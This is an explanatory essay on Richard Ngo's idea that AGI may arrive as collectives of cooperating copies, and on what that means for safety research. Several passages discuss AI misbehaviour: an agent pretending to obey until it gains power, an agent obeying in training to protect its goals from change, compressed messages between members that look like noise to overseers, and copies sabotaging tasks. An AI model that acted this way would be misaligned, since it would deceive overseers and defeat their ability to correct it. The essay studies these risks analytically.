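# Richard Ngo's "AGIs as collectives" and what it implies for AI safety research

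## What a collective AGI is and why Ngo expects one

A collective AGI is a group of generally intelligent AIs that work together closely enough for an observer to treat them as one system. The term comes from Richard Ngo, who has worked on alignment at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI. He now does independent research on multi-agent intelligence, according to MATS's profile *Richard Ngo*. He set out the idea in *AGIs as collectives*, posted on 22 May 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. The post is the fourth in his sequence *Shaping safer goals*, and he called the techniques proposed in that sequence "speculative brainstorming". When Wei Dai asked in the comments which success story he had in mind, Ngo answered that he had mainly wanted to describe "a way the world might be".

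Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks about as well as people can, including tasks it was not trained on. Alignment is the work of making an AI try to do what its designers or users intend. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo (2022) calls goals misaligned when they are very undesirable from a human point of view, and argues that AGIs will probably pursue such goals unless people take substantial action to prevent it.

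Most discussion of this problem has been about one powerful AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes the standard picture as a single opaque agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, noted in its summary of Ngo's sequence that much safety work considers a single agent and the reward that directly shapes its actions.

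Ngo's alternative starts from how humans might look to chimpanzees. Humans became a threat to them because millions of people went through cultural evolution, which made humanity as a whole far more capable than any of its members. No individual was ever clever enough to take over the world. If AIs can cooperate in a comparable way, measuring the intelligence of one AI will understate the capabilities people have to deal with.

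Ngo first wrote "population AGI" and changed it to "collective AGI" to match Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly outstrips any current cognitive system across many very general domains. He also describes two other forms of superintelligence, one that thinks faster than people and one that thinks better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, says the collective form does best on work that splits into parts. Ngo's term differs from Bostrom's in that the group need not outperform every current system, but each member must be generally intelligent on its own. This rules out what later writers call patchwork AGI, where only the network as a whole is general.

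### Training agents among each other

Ngo gives two routes to a collective. One is multi-agent training, in which developers train several AIs in a shared environment where they compete or cooperate. He thinks there is a "reasonably high probability" that AGI will come about this way, and his reason concerns the supply of training tasks. In *Multi-agent safety*, the post that opens the sequence, Ngo points out that an AGI needs a curriculum, a series of datasets or environments that build up general cognitive skills. Designing one by hand may be very hard, so it is natural to look for a way to automate this.

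Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, use a solitary version of Go to show how a learner can run out of things to learn. A lone player who wants to surround as much of the board as possible only has to place stones along the edge, and after discovering this has nothing left to learn. With an opponent, the same board has kept people busy for millennia. Leibo et al. use the term "autocurriculum" for the sequence of challenges that learners create for one another as each adapts to the rest. Self-play is the simplest case. An AI that plays against past versions of itself always has an opponent of about the right strength, and the next opponent will be able to exploit any errors it makes.

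A fuller example is the hide-and-seek experiment at OpenAI described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). It put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them, and seekers earned the reverse. Agents got no reward for touching objects. At first they just ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to climb in over ramps, and after another 10 million, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. The researchers expected no further strategies. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the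 box to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

Such a sequence can also stall. Leibo and colleagues point out that players in a contest structured like rock-paper-scissors may cycle through the same strategies forever, and that an AI can fall into the same loop if it forgets how to beat old opponents. Successful self-play therefore usually keeps a varied set of past versions to play against. Baker and colleagues tested whether the skills agents learned from hide-and-seek carried over to other tasks, such as navigation and construction. The trained agents did better than agents that started from scratch on a number of these tasks, though not drastically. Competition can clearly produce strategies that nobody specified, but this experiment is weak evidence that it produces general intelligence.

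Ngo has in mind much richer environments, in which agents are rewarded only for gathering virtual food but, as they compete for it, work out theories of their simulated physics, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Our ancestors weren't selected for being good at today's jobs, but they evolved abstraction, long-term memory and an understanding of other minds, which allow a person to learn a modern occupation in only a few years.

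Developers have since built broadly capable models in a different way, by training large networks to predict text and then refining them. Ngo named GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as the existing AI closest to his pattern of long general training followed by a little fine-tuning. The multi-agent route therefore looks less likely than it did in May 2020, at least as the main source of general ability, but the case for collectives does not depend on it.

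### Copying one trained AGI

Even if developers train a single AGI by itself, they will have strong reasons to copy it, because more copies do more useful work. Ngo argues that if this work produces new knowledge, it is efficient to put the copies in contact so that they can share it. Drexler favours a different model of advanced AI, but he explains why sharing knowledge is so much easier for software than for people. Every child has to learn elementary mathematics from scratch, which takes millions of person-years in total each year, whereas a trained skill can be downloaded to another machine. Systems can also pool their experience, so a thousand of them working in similar settings gather a given amount in a thousandth of the time one would need.

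A rough calculation shows how many copies of a language model its training hardware could run. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on D tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and generating one token takes about 2N. In the time needed for training, the same hardware could therefore generate about 6ND / 2N = 3D tokens, whatever the size of the model. For example, if D is 10 trillion and training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the hardware could generate 30 trillion tokens in that time, about 3.5 million a second. At 50 tokens a second for each copy, it could run roughly 69,000 copies at once.

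The real number would probably be lower for demanding work. During training, the hardware processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, while a copy writing something new must produce one token after another, which uses the chips less efficiently. Each copy also needs memory for the text it is working on. If the model has 70 billion parameters and each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the training run above takes about 1,200 chips. With 80 gigabytes on each chip, 69,000 copies would have 1.4 gigabytes apiece, even before setting aside memory for the model's parameters. A copy working on a long document or a large program can need tens of gigabytes. At 40 gigabytes each, the same chips would hold at most about 2,400 copies. The number could also be higher than these estimates, because a company may own far more hardware than it used for one training run, and engineers keep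 finding ways to generate text more efficiently.

The number of copies is a poor guide to what they could achieve together. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, the commenter PhilGoetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed organisation, since scientists cannot absorb or even notice most of what their colleagues produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. AIs that share what they learn directly might avoid the organisational problem, but they would have no special protection against a shortage of easy discoveries.

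### How a collective differs from modules and from services

Ngo distinguishes a collective AGI from two other kinds of AI system whose parts work together. One is a single AGI with several modules. The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), Drexler's model of advanced AI as a system of linked services, each built for a limited task. In one of Drexler's examples, a translation service might draw on enormous knowledge of the world and still have no aim beyond translating text.

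| | Single AGI with modules | CAIS | Collective AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the parts | One process trains all the modules together on one objective | Developers build each service for its own task | Training shapes each member individually; cooperation arises because it suits the members |
| Likeness of the parts | Modules specialise | Services differ by task | Members are fairly alike and may start out identical |
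| Generality of each part | Narrow | Narrow or bounded | General, so a member can fill many roles |
| Goals of each part | No large-scale goals of its own | Limited by the task | Possibly goals of any scale |

The last two rows matter most. A module or a translation service is useful only in its own role, while any member of a collective could in principle take over another's work and could have goals that extend far beyond its current task. Ngo left open whether this makes the collective more or less safe than a single AGI of equal ability.

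Drexler would not accept so sharp a contrast. Some of the services in his model develop new services, so the system as a whole has general ability even though no component needs it, and some services are themselves agents. He also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. The first row of the table describes agents that developed in competition with one another, which does not fit copies of a single AGI. The copies all come from one training process with one objective, and only their way of working together has to emerge later. They would also begin with the same goals, whatever those are. Ngo's two routes lead to rather different groups, and an argument about one will not always apply to the other.

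### From a possibility to the default

In September 2020 Ngo made a stronger claim in *AGI safety from first principles*, his longer case for worrying about AGI. He wrote in its chapter on superintelligence that collective AGIs should be our default expectation for how superintelligence will be deployed. By superintelligence he means an AI that outperforms all of humanity working in coordination. In May he had started from multi-agent training and added copying as a second consideration, but the September argument relies mainly on copying.

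The chapter names three factors that will contribute more to AIs' intelligence as AIs improve. The first is replication. Duplicating an AI reproduces all its skills and costs far less than training it, which already involves running many copies at high speed. Duplicating today's narrower AIs lets people apply them more widely but doesn't extend what they can do. An AGI, though, could break a hard problem into pieces and give them to its copies, so the group could complete tasks that no single copy could.

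Ngo admits that poor coordination could spoil this, but he argues that AGIs should eventually surpass people at the skills coordination needs, such as using language and modelling other minds. His second factor is cultural learning, in which members learn from one another and pass on their own discoveries. The comparison with chimpanzees applies here too, and Ngo adds that humans have probably not reached the limit of this ability. The third factor is recursive improvement, in which AGIs improve the methods for training their successors, which then do the same for theirs. Ngo prefers to describe this as AIs advancing AI research, whereas earlier writers tended to imagine an AI rewriting its own code. This is partly because duplication is so easy that it hardly matters whether an AI improves itself or builds a similar successor.

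The argument for replication seems to me the strongest of the three, because it assumes only that an AGI is easy to copy and that there is more work than one copy can do.

Cultural learning and recursive improvement both depend on how well the copies work together. In 2020, Ngo had little evidence about this beyond the example of humans.

### Where one AI ends and many begin

Donald Hobson, commenting on the May post, doubted that the distinction between one AI and many is real. Hobson granted that some cases are clear but thought many are mixtures, like the icy lumps in the outer solar system that may or may not count as planets. Hobson's example was iterated distillation and amplification, a proposed training method in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate a person who can consult copies of the previous model. The result is a single network, but if each round of imitation loses nothing,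 it does the work of an exponentially large number of people consulting one another.

Hobson suggested two ways to decide whether there are several AIs or just one. There are several if they have different ultimate goals, so that game theory describes how they interact, or if two sets of computers would both still pursue goals effectively after every cable between them was cut. Hobson also listed nine degrees of similarity between running AIs, from bit-for-bit identity, through a shared network with separate memories, to entirely different architectures.

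The two tests give different answers in the case that Ngo considers most likely, where the copies share a goal. They count as one AI on the first test because they have no conflict for game theory to describe. They count as many on the second because each would keep running if the cables were cut. The hide-and-seek agents are also hard to classify. In all the experiments that Baker and colleagues reported, the agents shared network parameters and were rewarded as a team, but each observed and acted separately. When the researchers gave each agent its own parameters, the same six stages appeared after more training.

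In a footnote to the September chapter, Ngo agreed that the distinction between a single AGI and a collective may not make sense in every case, because the modules of a single AGI might be very intelligent in their own right. But he thought it unlikely that one AGI would contain hundreds or thousands of generally intelligent modules, so he expected the distinction to be useful in practice. This argument is less helpful for collectives that resemble a single AGI. A thousand copies with one goal and a constantly shared memory fit Ngo's definition of a collective, but they might still behave much like one AI running in a thousand places.

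## How a collective compares with a single AGI of equal ability

A thousand AGIs would be more dangerous than one of them simply because they could do more. To exclude this effect, Ngo compares a collective with a single AGI that matches the members' combined capacity for the highest-level intellectual work, such as scientific research and strategic decisions.

Two systems that are equal in this sense may still differ in speed. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work both alone and in teams of up to nine copies. On hard olympiad proofs, the full team scored 39.0%, and a single copy that had to write as much text as the whole team scored 38.8%. They calculated that the team needed 48 minutes per problem and the single copy needed 132. A collective and a single AGI that are equally good at research could therefore respond to a crisis at very different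 speeds.

Ngo calls one system safer than another if it has less of the properties that the main arguments for danger depend on. He lists goal-directedness, unbounded goals, a lack of interpretability, and the desire and ability to improve itself. Wei Dai disputed this use of "safer", but the definition explains why Ngo chose his comparisons.

### Reading the messages

Ngo first hopes that people will find a collective easier to interpret than a single AGI. Its members need a standard language to exchange information, and people may be able to read it. The modules of a single AGI develop together, so they may communicate in specialised ways that mean nothing outside the network. Human language carries much less information than thought does, but developers could let AIs exchange data at any speed. Ngo therefore suggests limiting how much information members can exchange, to make the group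 more interpretable.

Hobson replied to Ngo that limiting how much the AIs can communicate could make their messages either easier or harder to understand. If they have one important bit to send and gigabytes of slightly useful data, a limit of one bit reveals which bit is important. But a tight limit also encourages compression, and perfectly compressed data looks like noise to anyone who can't decompress it, because compression removes the regular patterns that code-breakers look for.

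Suppose the members use only four messages: "done" half the time, "waiting" a quarter of the time, and "failed" and "need help" an eighth of the time each. They could code these as 0, 10, 110 and 111. This takes 1.75 bits per message on average, compared with 2 bits if every message has the same length, and no code for single messages can do better. In the resulting stream, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before it. Someone who intercepted the stream without knowing the code couldn't distinguish it from a record of coin tosses.

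Milder pressure has so far had less worrying effects on language models. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of small models with a reward that shrank as the team generated more text. In a task that required members to pool private numbers, the teams learned to send fewer messages, and by the end of training each member announced its number exactly once in about 80% of teams. Zarov and colleagues found that their model's reasoning became more concise and telegraphic during training, though the messages quoted in the paper are still in plain English. Neither experiment tightly limited the channel, so Hobson's worry remains untested.

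Hobson also didn't mention that messages show only what members tell each other. Each member is itself an AGI, and its own thinking may be as hard to read as that of any other AGI of its size. The collective is therefore easier to read than a single AGI only if much of the important reasoning passes between members. Developers also have reasons to let members share more information. In Avalon-M1, every agent can read any teammate's full working record, and on software projects the specialists made heavy use of the lead engineer's record.

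### Changing the structure

The members of a collective need norms for working together, and these norms help them solve problems. For instance, the structure of a debate can make the claims in it easier or harder to judge. Ngo points out that a collective could redesign its own norms to improve the flow of information. The modules of a single AGI fit together more rigidly because an optimiser shaped them as one system, and this probably makes them more efficient. Ngo thinks doubling the size of one person's brain would add far more intelligence than giving that person a partner. But people find it much easier to improve how they coordinate than how their brains work.

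Ngo doesn't say what these differences mean for safety. Judging by his list of dangerous properties, the collective's flexibility seems to make it more dangerous, because it could get better at research by reorganising itself, without further training. But that flexibility would also let developers restructure the group without altering any of its networks. The single AGI's efficiency matters less, because the comparison already assumes that both systems can do the same work, so being more efficient would mainly mean needing less hardware.

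Hobson objected that many of the reasons brains are hard to modify don't apply to AIs, and that Ngo had given no evidence that the internal structure of an AGI must be hard to change. An engineer can copy a network, alter the copy, test it and discard it if it is worse, which nobody can do with a brain. This is a good objection to the analogy with brains, although an engineer who can undo a change still has to work out which change to make.

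The other half of Ngo's claim, that groups can reorganise easily, has more support. Zarov and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, in which a team of a hundred agents had only messaging tools. About a dozen agents became sub-leads between the lead and the rest on formal mathematics tasks, but the same model worked without that layer on a knowledge-base task.

### Retraining a group

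Developers who want to give a single AGI new goals can train it on a new objective the same way they trained it on the old one. Ngo warns that if they trained the members of a collective individually, they may have no good method of credit assignment, which means working out how much each member contributed to the group's result.

He takes his example of the difficulty from Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017). *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* describes a football team of two AIs whose only reward is the number of goals the team scores. If one player becomes the better scorer, the other learns to avoid shooting, because its shots lead to worse results on average, and it then gets no further practice. Sunehag and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem.

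An invented example shows how a team can lose a valuable skill in this way. A team earns 10 points a round until one agent begins to use a new skill, which disrupts its teammate and reduces the team's reward to 7. If the teammate had 20 rounds to adjust, the team would then earn 14 points a round. It would lose 60 points during the adjustment and recover them over the next 15 rounds. But the agent's training responds to rewards as they arrive, so each low-reward round makes the agent less likely to use the skill, and it drops the skill before the teammate has adjusted.

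Value decomposition is a way of dividing the credit. Let Q_total be the reward that the team can expect from now on, given what the agents have observed and what they do next, with later rewards counting for a little less. For two agents, the method assumes that

Q_total = Q_1 + Q_2

where Q_1 depends only on the first agent's observations and actions, and Q_2 only on the second's. Neither agent receives a reward of its own. The networks compute both values, and training adjusts them so that their sum better predicts the team's reward. If the team tends to score after the first agent does something, and nothing in the second agent's observations predicts this, most of the credit goes to Q_1. After training, the agents can act separately, because the action with the highest Q_1 and the action with the highest Q_2 together give the highest total. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for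 Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds the caution that Q_1 by itself doesn't estimate an expected reward. Only the sum has to be right, so adding 5 to Q_1 and subtracting 5 from Q_2 would change nothing.

Sunehag and colleagues tested this on seven two-player tasks in small grid worlds. Value decomposition did much better than letting each agent learn directly from the team's reward, and better than having one controller choose both agents' actions. In a game about fetching objects, an agent's own value rose just before it delivered one, even though the points went to the whole team. But on a map with only one corridor, the lazy agent problem came back unless the two agents shared network weights. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits their paper with starting a popular line of similar methods.

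Value decomposition would not necessarily save the new skill in the invented example. Suppose the team would earn 8 points if the teammate adjusted but the first agent kept to its old skill. The rewards per round are then:

| | Teammate plays as before | Teammate has adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| First agent uses its old skill | 10 | 8 |
| First agent uses its new skill | 7 | 14 |

The new skill lowers the team's score by 3 points if the teammate plays as before and raises it by 6 if the teammate has adjusted. If the first agent can't observe which is the case, Q_1 averages over both. If the teammate has adjusted in a fraction p of the rounds, the new skill's advantage in Q_1 is −3(1 − p) + 6p = 9p − 3, which is positive only when p is more than a third. Early in training p is close to zero, so the agent still gives up the skill. The method helps show which agent earned a reward, but it can't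 make two agents change at the same time.

Ngo thought that retraining would be especially hard for a collective made of copies of an AGI trained alone, since techniques for training groups might lag behind those for training single AGIs. But copies also have a large advantage, because developers can retrain one by itself and then copy it again. They need to assign credit within the group only if the new goal is about teamwork.

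### How developers train teams of language models

Publicly described methods for training language models in teams are often simpler than value decomposition. In Zarov and colleagues' system, one copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists. The whole team receives one reward. Training compares 16 attempts at the same task and reinforces everything that every member wrote in the better attempts, without estimating each member's contribution. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, with single-agent runs included in the average.

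Jha and colleagues use nearly the same rule for teams of four, with no chief executive or assigned roles. They sample eight attempts at each problem and give every member of a team the score

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where R is the team's reward. If two of the eight teams succeed and earn 0.9 each while the others earn nothing, the mean is 0.225 and the standard deviation about 0.39. Every member of the successful teams gets about 1.7, including any that did nothing useful, and everyone else gets about −0.6. Over many problems, behaviour that is equally common in successful and failed teams cancels out, and training strengthens whatever sets the successful ones apart.

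This rule could save the new skill in the invented example, but only if some attempt includes both agents' changes. If each agent independently tries its change in 10% of attempts, both changes occur together in 1% of attempts. A batch of 16 then has about a 15% chance of including an attempt that earns 14. If three agents had to change together, the chance would be under 2%. Zarov and colleagues needed large batches, and they say it is unclear whether their approach alone would work for hundreds of agents.

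Other developers avoid the problem or try to measure contributions. According to Zarov and colleagues, the makers of Kimi K2.5 train only the agent that assigns the work and leave the others unchanged, partly because it is unclear which agents deserve the credit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's developers add a bonus for collaboration to the team's reward. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes separate rewards for sharing information, asking for it and answering privately. These rewards are applied to the relevant parts of each message.

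*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares several credit rules on a single run. A plain team reward gave a member that had made only wrong claims as much credit as the members that had found the right answer. Shapley credit instead averages what a member adds over every order in which the members could have joined the team. If two members report the same finding, whichever joins first adds its full value and the other adds nothing, so each gets half. Wrong claims count against the member that made them.

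Rewarding members individually can also discourage cooperation. In Jha and colleagues' number-pooling task, teams of four succeeded 93% of the time after training on a shared reward. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct answer, teams succeeded 13% of the time, because sending a number helped only the others and many agents stopped sending theirs. In a maze search, where a teammate's report could help an agent find the exit, the two kinds of reward worked about equally well.

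These systems only partly fit the contrast Ngo drew in 2020. One process trains all the members on one objective, which he regarded as a mark of a single AGI, but each member can do any of the work. Developers can retrain such a team much as they would a single model. Sharing the reward makes the training signal noisier. Nobody knows how much noisier it was for Avalon-M1, because its developers couldn't afford to train a single agent with the same amount of computing for comparison.

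### When a group acts as one agent

Ngo finds goal-directedness, or how far a system's behaviour is organised around particular outcomes, the hardest property to compare. He thinks a collective is likely to be less goal-directed than an equally intelligent single AGI, because members with different goals will push it in different directions. But competition between members could also make the whole group behave dangerously. Similarly, competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees, whatever any one company wants. If developers also find the group hard to retrain, they may not know how to intervene.

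The hopeful half of this argument depends on the members having different goals. That is plausible for agents that developed while competing with one another, but copies of one AGI would start out with the same goals, so there would be nothing to cancel out. Even different goals might not cancel out, because the members might bargain and then act together on the result. This possibility is related to Ngo's later theory of coalitional agency.

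Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a formal test for when a group counts as one agent. It uses two models. The detailed one contains every member, and each member chooses the best strategy it can, given the others' strategies. The simple one replaces the group with a single agent that pursues one goal. The simple model is a valid summary if, for every change y that it is meant to cover,

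P(τ(V); y) = P*(V*; ω(y))

Here V stands for the actions and events in the detailed model, τ translates them into the terms of the simple model, V*, and ω translates the change y. The left side is the result of applying the change to the individual members and then translating the outcome into the simple model's terms. The right side is what the single agent would do after the translated change. The two must agree, and if the members could settle into several stable outcomes, the simple model must allow the same ones. Jørgensen and colleagues also define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently in at least some circumstances, because otherwise a rock would count as an agent that is indifferent to everything.

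One of their examples has two agents with exactly the same goal. Each chooses 0 or 1. Both get 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. But two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, since either would lose its point by switching alone. The group therefore fails the test, even though its members want the same thing. It passes if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice, because both then pick 1. Copies of one AGI might well reason this way, since each would know a lot about how the other thinks.

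A group whose members disagree can also behave like a single agent, depending on how it combines their preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who had different preferences about pollution and voted on their country's level. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the outcome by treating each country as a single agent. These predictions had 89% less error than a forecast that ignored the changes when the median vote decided the level, but 9% more error when a randomly chosen citizen decided it.

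So the variety of goals in a collective is a poor guide to how goal-directed it will be. The test is better, but applying it to a group of AGIs would require knowing how each member would respond to changes nobody has tried. A group that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since the test only checks whether it has a goal. The equilibrium models in the paper also leave out how agents behave while they are still learning, and its suggestions for groups of language models are only starting points for research.

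### Why training matters more than number

Ngo concludes that whether a collective is more dangerous than an equally intelligent single AGI will depend mainly on how its members are trained. If both receive the same kind of training, he finds it much less clear which is preferable. He asks for more arguments on either side because they could influence how developers train AGIs. For example, developers may have to choose between making each AI more intelligent and running more copies so that they learn to cooperate on a larger scale. They could also encourage or discourage detailed communication between the AIs. In a follow-up post, Ngo argues that collectives might be safer because developers could deploy them in more restricted ways.

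Ngo's verdict on the four comparisons seems right, since none of them gives either system a clear advantage. But holding the training fixed is harder than he suggests, because developers of a collective must choose whether to reward each member or the whole team, and developers of a single AGI have no such choice. In the number-pooling task, this choice alone determined whether the agents shared what they knew.

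## What the idea implies for choosing safety research

Ngo ends the 2020 post by asking only for more argument about the merits of each type of AGI, since the conclusions could affect how developers train one. He doesn't suggest that safety researchers should switch from one problem to another. He gives his opinions on that in other posts and in exchanges with readers, and they are more modest than one might expect from someone who thinks collectives are the default.

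### Motives that nobody chose

Ngo's most concrete research proposal, in *Multi-agent safety*, concerns agents like those that compete for virtual food in his simulated world. He expects their reward function, the rule that scores their behaviour during training, to cover only something simple like the food, because developers can't easily recognise and reward an advance in abstract thought. The agents' goals will then depend largely on what helped them compete with rivals and cooperate with allies.

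Developers could penalise bad behaviour, and researchers are working on scalable oversight, methods for judging AIs that are more capable than their judges. Both still require someone to decide what counts as bad. An agent that corners the food supply in a simulation, for example, has hurt nobody and may be learning to plan. Ngo points out that the simulated tasks exist only to build general skills, so it isn't clear what desirable behaviour would mean there.

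Ngo doesn't expect a short period of training on real work to fix an agent's goals either. Suppose an agent has learned to amass resources because they were useful in almost every situation it met. Its developers then briefly train it to be a chief executive who doesn't hoard anything for itself. The agent could lose the goal, or it could realize that it will get more in the long run by pretending to obey until it has more power. It would look like a good chief executive in both cases. Ngo thinks the pretence is more likely, because it takes only one extra inference, while losing the goal means undoing something that training reinforced for a very long time.

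An honest agent and one that only pretends to be honest get the same reward if they behave identically, so later training favours the honest one only if the pretender sometimes behaves worse. Ngo's claim that old motives survive later training is less secure. He bases it on the persistence of basic human drives, but a few years of schooling can't rewrite a person's genes, whereas further training can adjust every parameter in a network.

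The argument also depends less on groups than the title suggests. Ngo says that a complex environment could shape a single agent in much the same way as other agents would. Someone who accepts the chief-executive example therefore has a reason to study how motives form over long training, whether or not AGI turns out to be a collective.

### Teaching obedience early

Ngo's remedy is to shape agents' motives during the long first phase. People, or characters representing them, would give instructions inside the simulated world, and agents would receive a large reward for obeying or a large penalty for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that only obedience is reliably rewarded. Some could even be for things people would oppose in real life. The instructions should also come directly and recognisably from humans. Ngo argues that the spread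 of one's genes was too abstract a concept for human motivational systems to acquire, so evolution never got people to pursue it as such. He hopes plain commands will avoid a similar failure.

Ngo uses "obedience" to mean following the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording. When a commenter asked whether helpfulness would be a better target, Ngo thought the two were similar but preferred obedience, because an AI that does what people want might act before anyone has asked it to.

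Another commenter used the chief-executive example to argue against the proposal. If agents already want to survive and gather resources before they receive any instructions, they may learn that obeying people serves those ends, which also takes only one extra inference. The commenter added that other training proposals face the same difficulty.

Ngo agreed that this was a concern but hoped that timing would make a large difference. Training for a job might begin when 99% of an agent's training is over, and training in obedience when only 20% is. He thought 99% was probably too low for the human comparison, since 10,000 years of civilisation are only 0.005% of the roughly 200 million years since the first mammals. He also pointed out that instructions can directly oppose whatever the agents first wanted, which is much harder to arrange in the work of a chief executive.

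That second reply's success depends on whether disobedience is penalized inside the simulation or only in the training signal. If disobedient agents lose food or die in the simulation, an agent that cares only about food and survival will obey any order that harms it less than the penalty would. A bigger penalty only strengthens its selfish reason to obey. One critic of the proposal similarly argued that agents that obey for fear of death will stop obeying once they have left the simulation and no longer fear it. If the penalty exists only in the training signal, obeying an order to give up food brings the agent nothing it already wants, so training has to strengthen some other motive. But this advantage disappears if the agent understands that it is in training and obeys to protect its goals from change.

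The same critic saw a problem specific to groups, where agents can benefit by faking instructions to each other. If a population obeys a voice from the sky, for example, one agent could climb a tree and shout "bring food". The others would learn to distrust any instruction that didn't match the exact format they were used to, which is a poor basis for obedience in the real world.

The sequence contains several other ideas. Developers could encourage obedience by pairing a powerful agent with a weaker one that shares its goal and sees more of the environment. They could move agents into simpler and safer training once competition has made them intelligent. They could limit what a collective can do by removing members or cutting channels between them, without retraining any of them. In *Shaping safer goals*, Ngo says he isn't confident in any of his techniques as research directions, though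 he would like to see people explore them.

### Eight claims, one of them about collectives

In January 2021 Ngo separated eight claims that people tended to run together when they discussed AGIs in groups.

| Stage | Claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1. Multi-agent training is one of the likeliest routes to AGI | Competition and cooperation were central to the evolution of human intelligence |
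| Training | 2. It is one of the most dangerous routes | Rivalry may produce deception, manipulation and a hunger for power |
| Training | 3. Standard safety techniques won't work in it | Agents' incentives depend on the reward function in ways that are hard to predict |
| Training | 4. It makes important new safety techniques possible | Agents could learn group norms or obedience |
| Deployment | 5. The first AGIs will enter a world with many AIs that are nearly as good | A slightly worse version is usually easier to build, so someone builds it first |
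| Deployment | 6. Developers will deploy AGIs as collectives | Copies do more work and can share what they learn |
| Deployment | 7. Poor coordination between AGIs is a major source of existential risk | AIs that serve different people may interact in ways nobody foresaw |
| Deployment | 8. Conflict between AGIs could cause suffering on a large scale | A threat deters best when carrying it out would be terrible |

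The sixth is the collectives claim. Ngo thought all eight deserved more investigation but did not believe all of them were true as stated. He was most doubtful about the seventh, because he had seen little compelling explanation of how large numbers of aligned AIs could together cause a catastrophe. Its main defender, the researcher Andrew Critch, had cited the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms helped cause a sudden fall in the stock market. A commenter thought the times states had nearly started a nuclear war would have been a better example.

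Accepting the sixth claim doesn't require accepting the others. A company that runs a thousand copies of one AGI has a collective, even if the original trained alone and all the copies serve the same people. Claims 1 to 4 are irrelevant to that collective, and claims 7 and 8 matter only if it interacts with AIs that work for someone else or if its own copies come into conflict.

One reader objected to the second claim as well, noting that honesty, like deception, arose from humans' dealings with one another. Another reader replied with an example from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Suppose a gene makes its carriers rescue drowning children at a one-in-ten risk of dying themselves. A carrier's own child has an even chance of having the gene, so rescuing such children saves an average of five copies for each one lost. Rescuing distant cousins loses more copies than it saves, because they are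 less likely to have the gene.

By the same arithmetic, an AI that takes this risk for an exact copy of itself saves ten copies for each one lost. This kind of selection could make copies very loyal to each other, but it gives them no reason to be honest with people.

### Whether alignment research has to change

Ngo introduced the eight claims as reasons to move beyond the standard way of thinking about safety, which assumes a single AGI. One commenter objected that the four claims about deployment were reasons for AI governance to consider many systems, which it had always done. The commenter defined alignment narrowly, as ensuring that your AI is not working against you, and did not think those claims required technical alignment research to look beyond a single AGI.

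Ngo replied that each of the four claims affects which parts of alignment deserve attention. You might be confident that one AI isn't working against you but have doubts about a thousand copies of it working together. You might also trust an AI in almost every situation until you consider that anyone making a threat will choose an extreme one. Ngo supported the collectives claim, but he wrote, "I don't currently believe that this claim should significantly change alignment research". He allowed that further thought might turn up some ways it should.

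The commenter then argued that if engineering a pathogen became easier than building AGI, that might be a good reason to work on biosecurity, but it would be odd to call it a reason for AGI researchers to move to an "emerging technologies paradigm". Similarly, claims 7 and 8 point to other problems that may be more important than alignment, but they don't change what alignment researchers should do. The commenter also denied that AI safety as a whole had ever been only about one AGI, since people had long discussed worlds with several.

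Ngo called this "straightforwardly correct" and rewrote his opening line. But he still counted some technical work on the eighth claim as alignment, namely work that aims to prevent AGIs from being misaligned in ways that lead them to make threats.

Ngo didn't have to give up the example of the thousand copies, because it fits the commenter's own definition. If a company relies on the whole group, the group is the AI system that must not work against the company. How much this changes research depends on how the group might fail. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotaging its task, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 1,000 copies does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To reduce that to 1%, developers would have to reduce each copy's chance to about 1 in 100,000. This target is much stricter, but researchers could pursue it with the methods they already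 use on single AIs.

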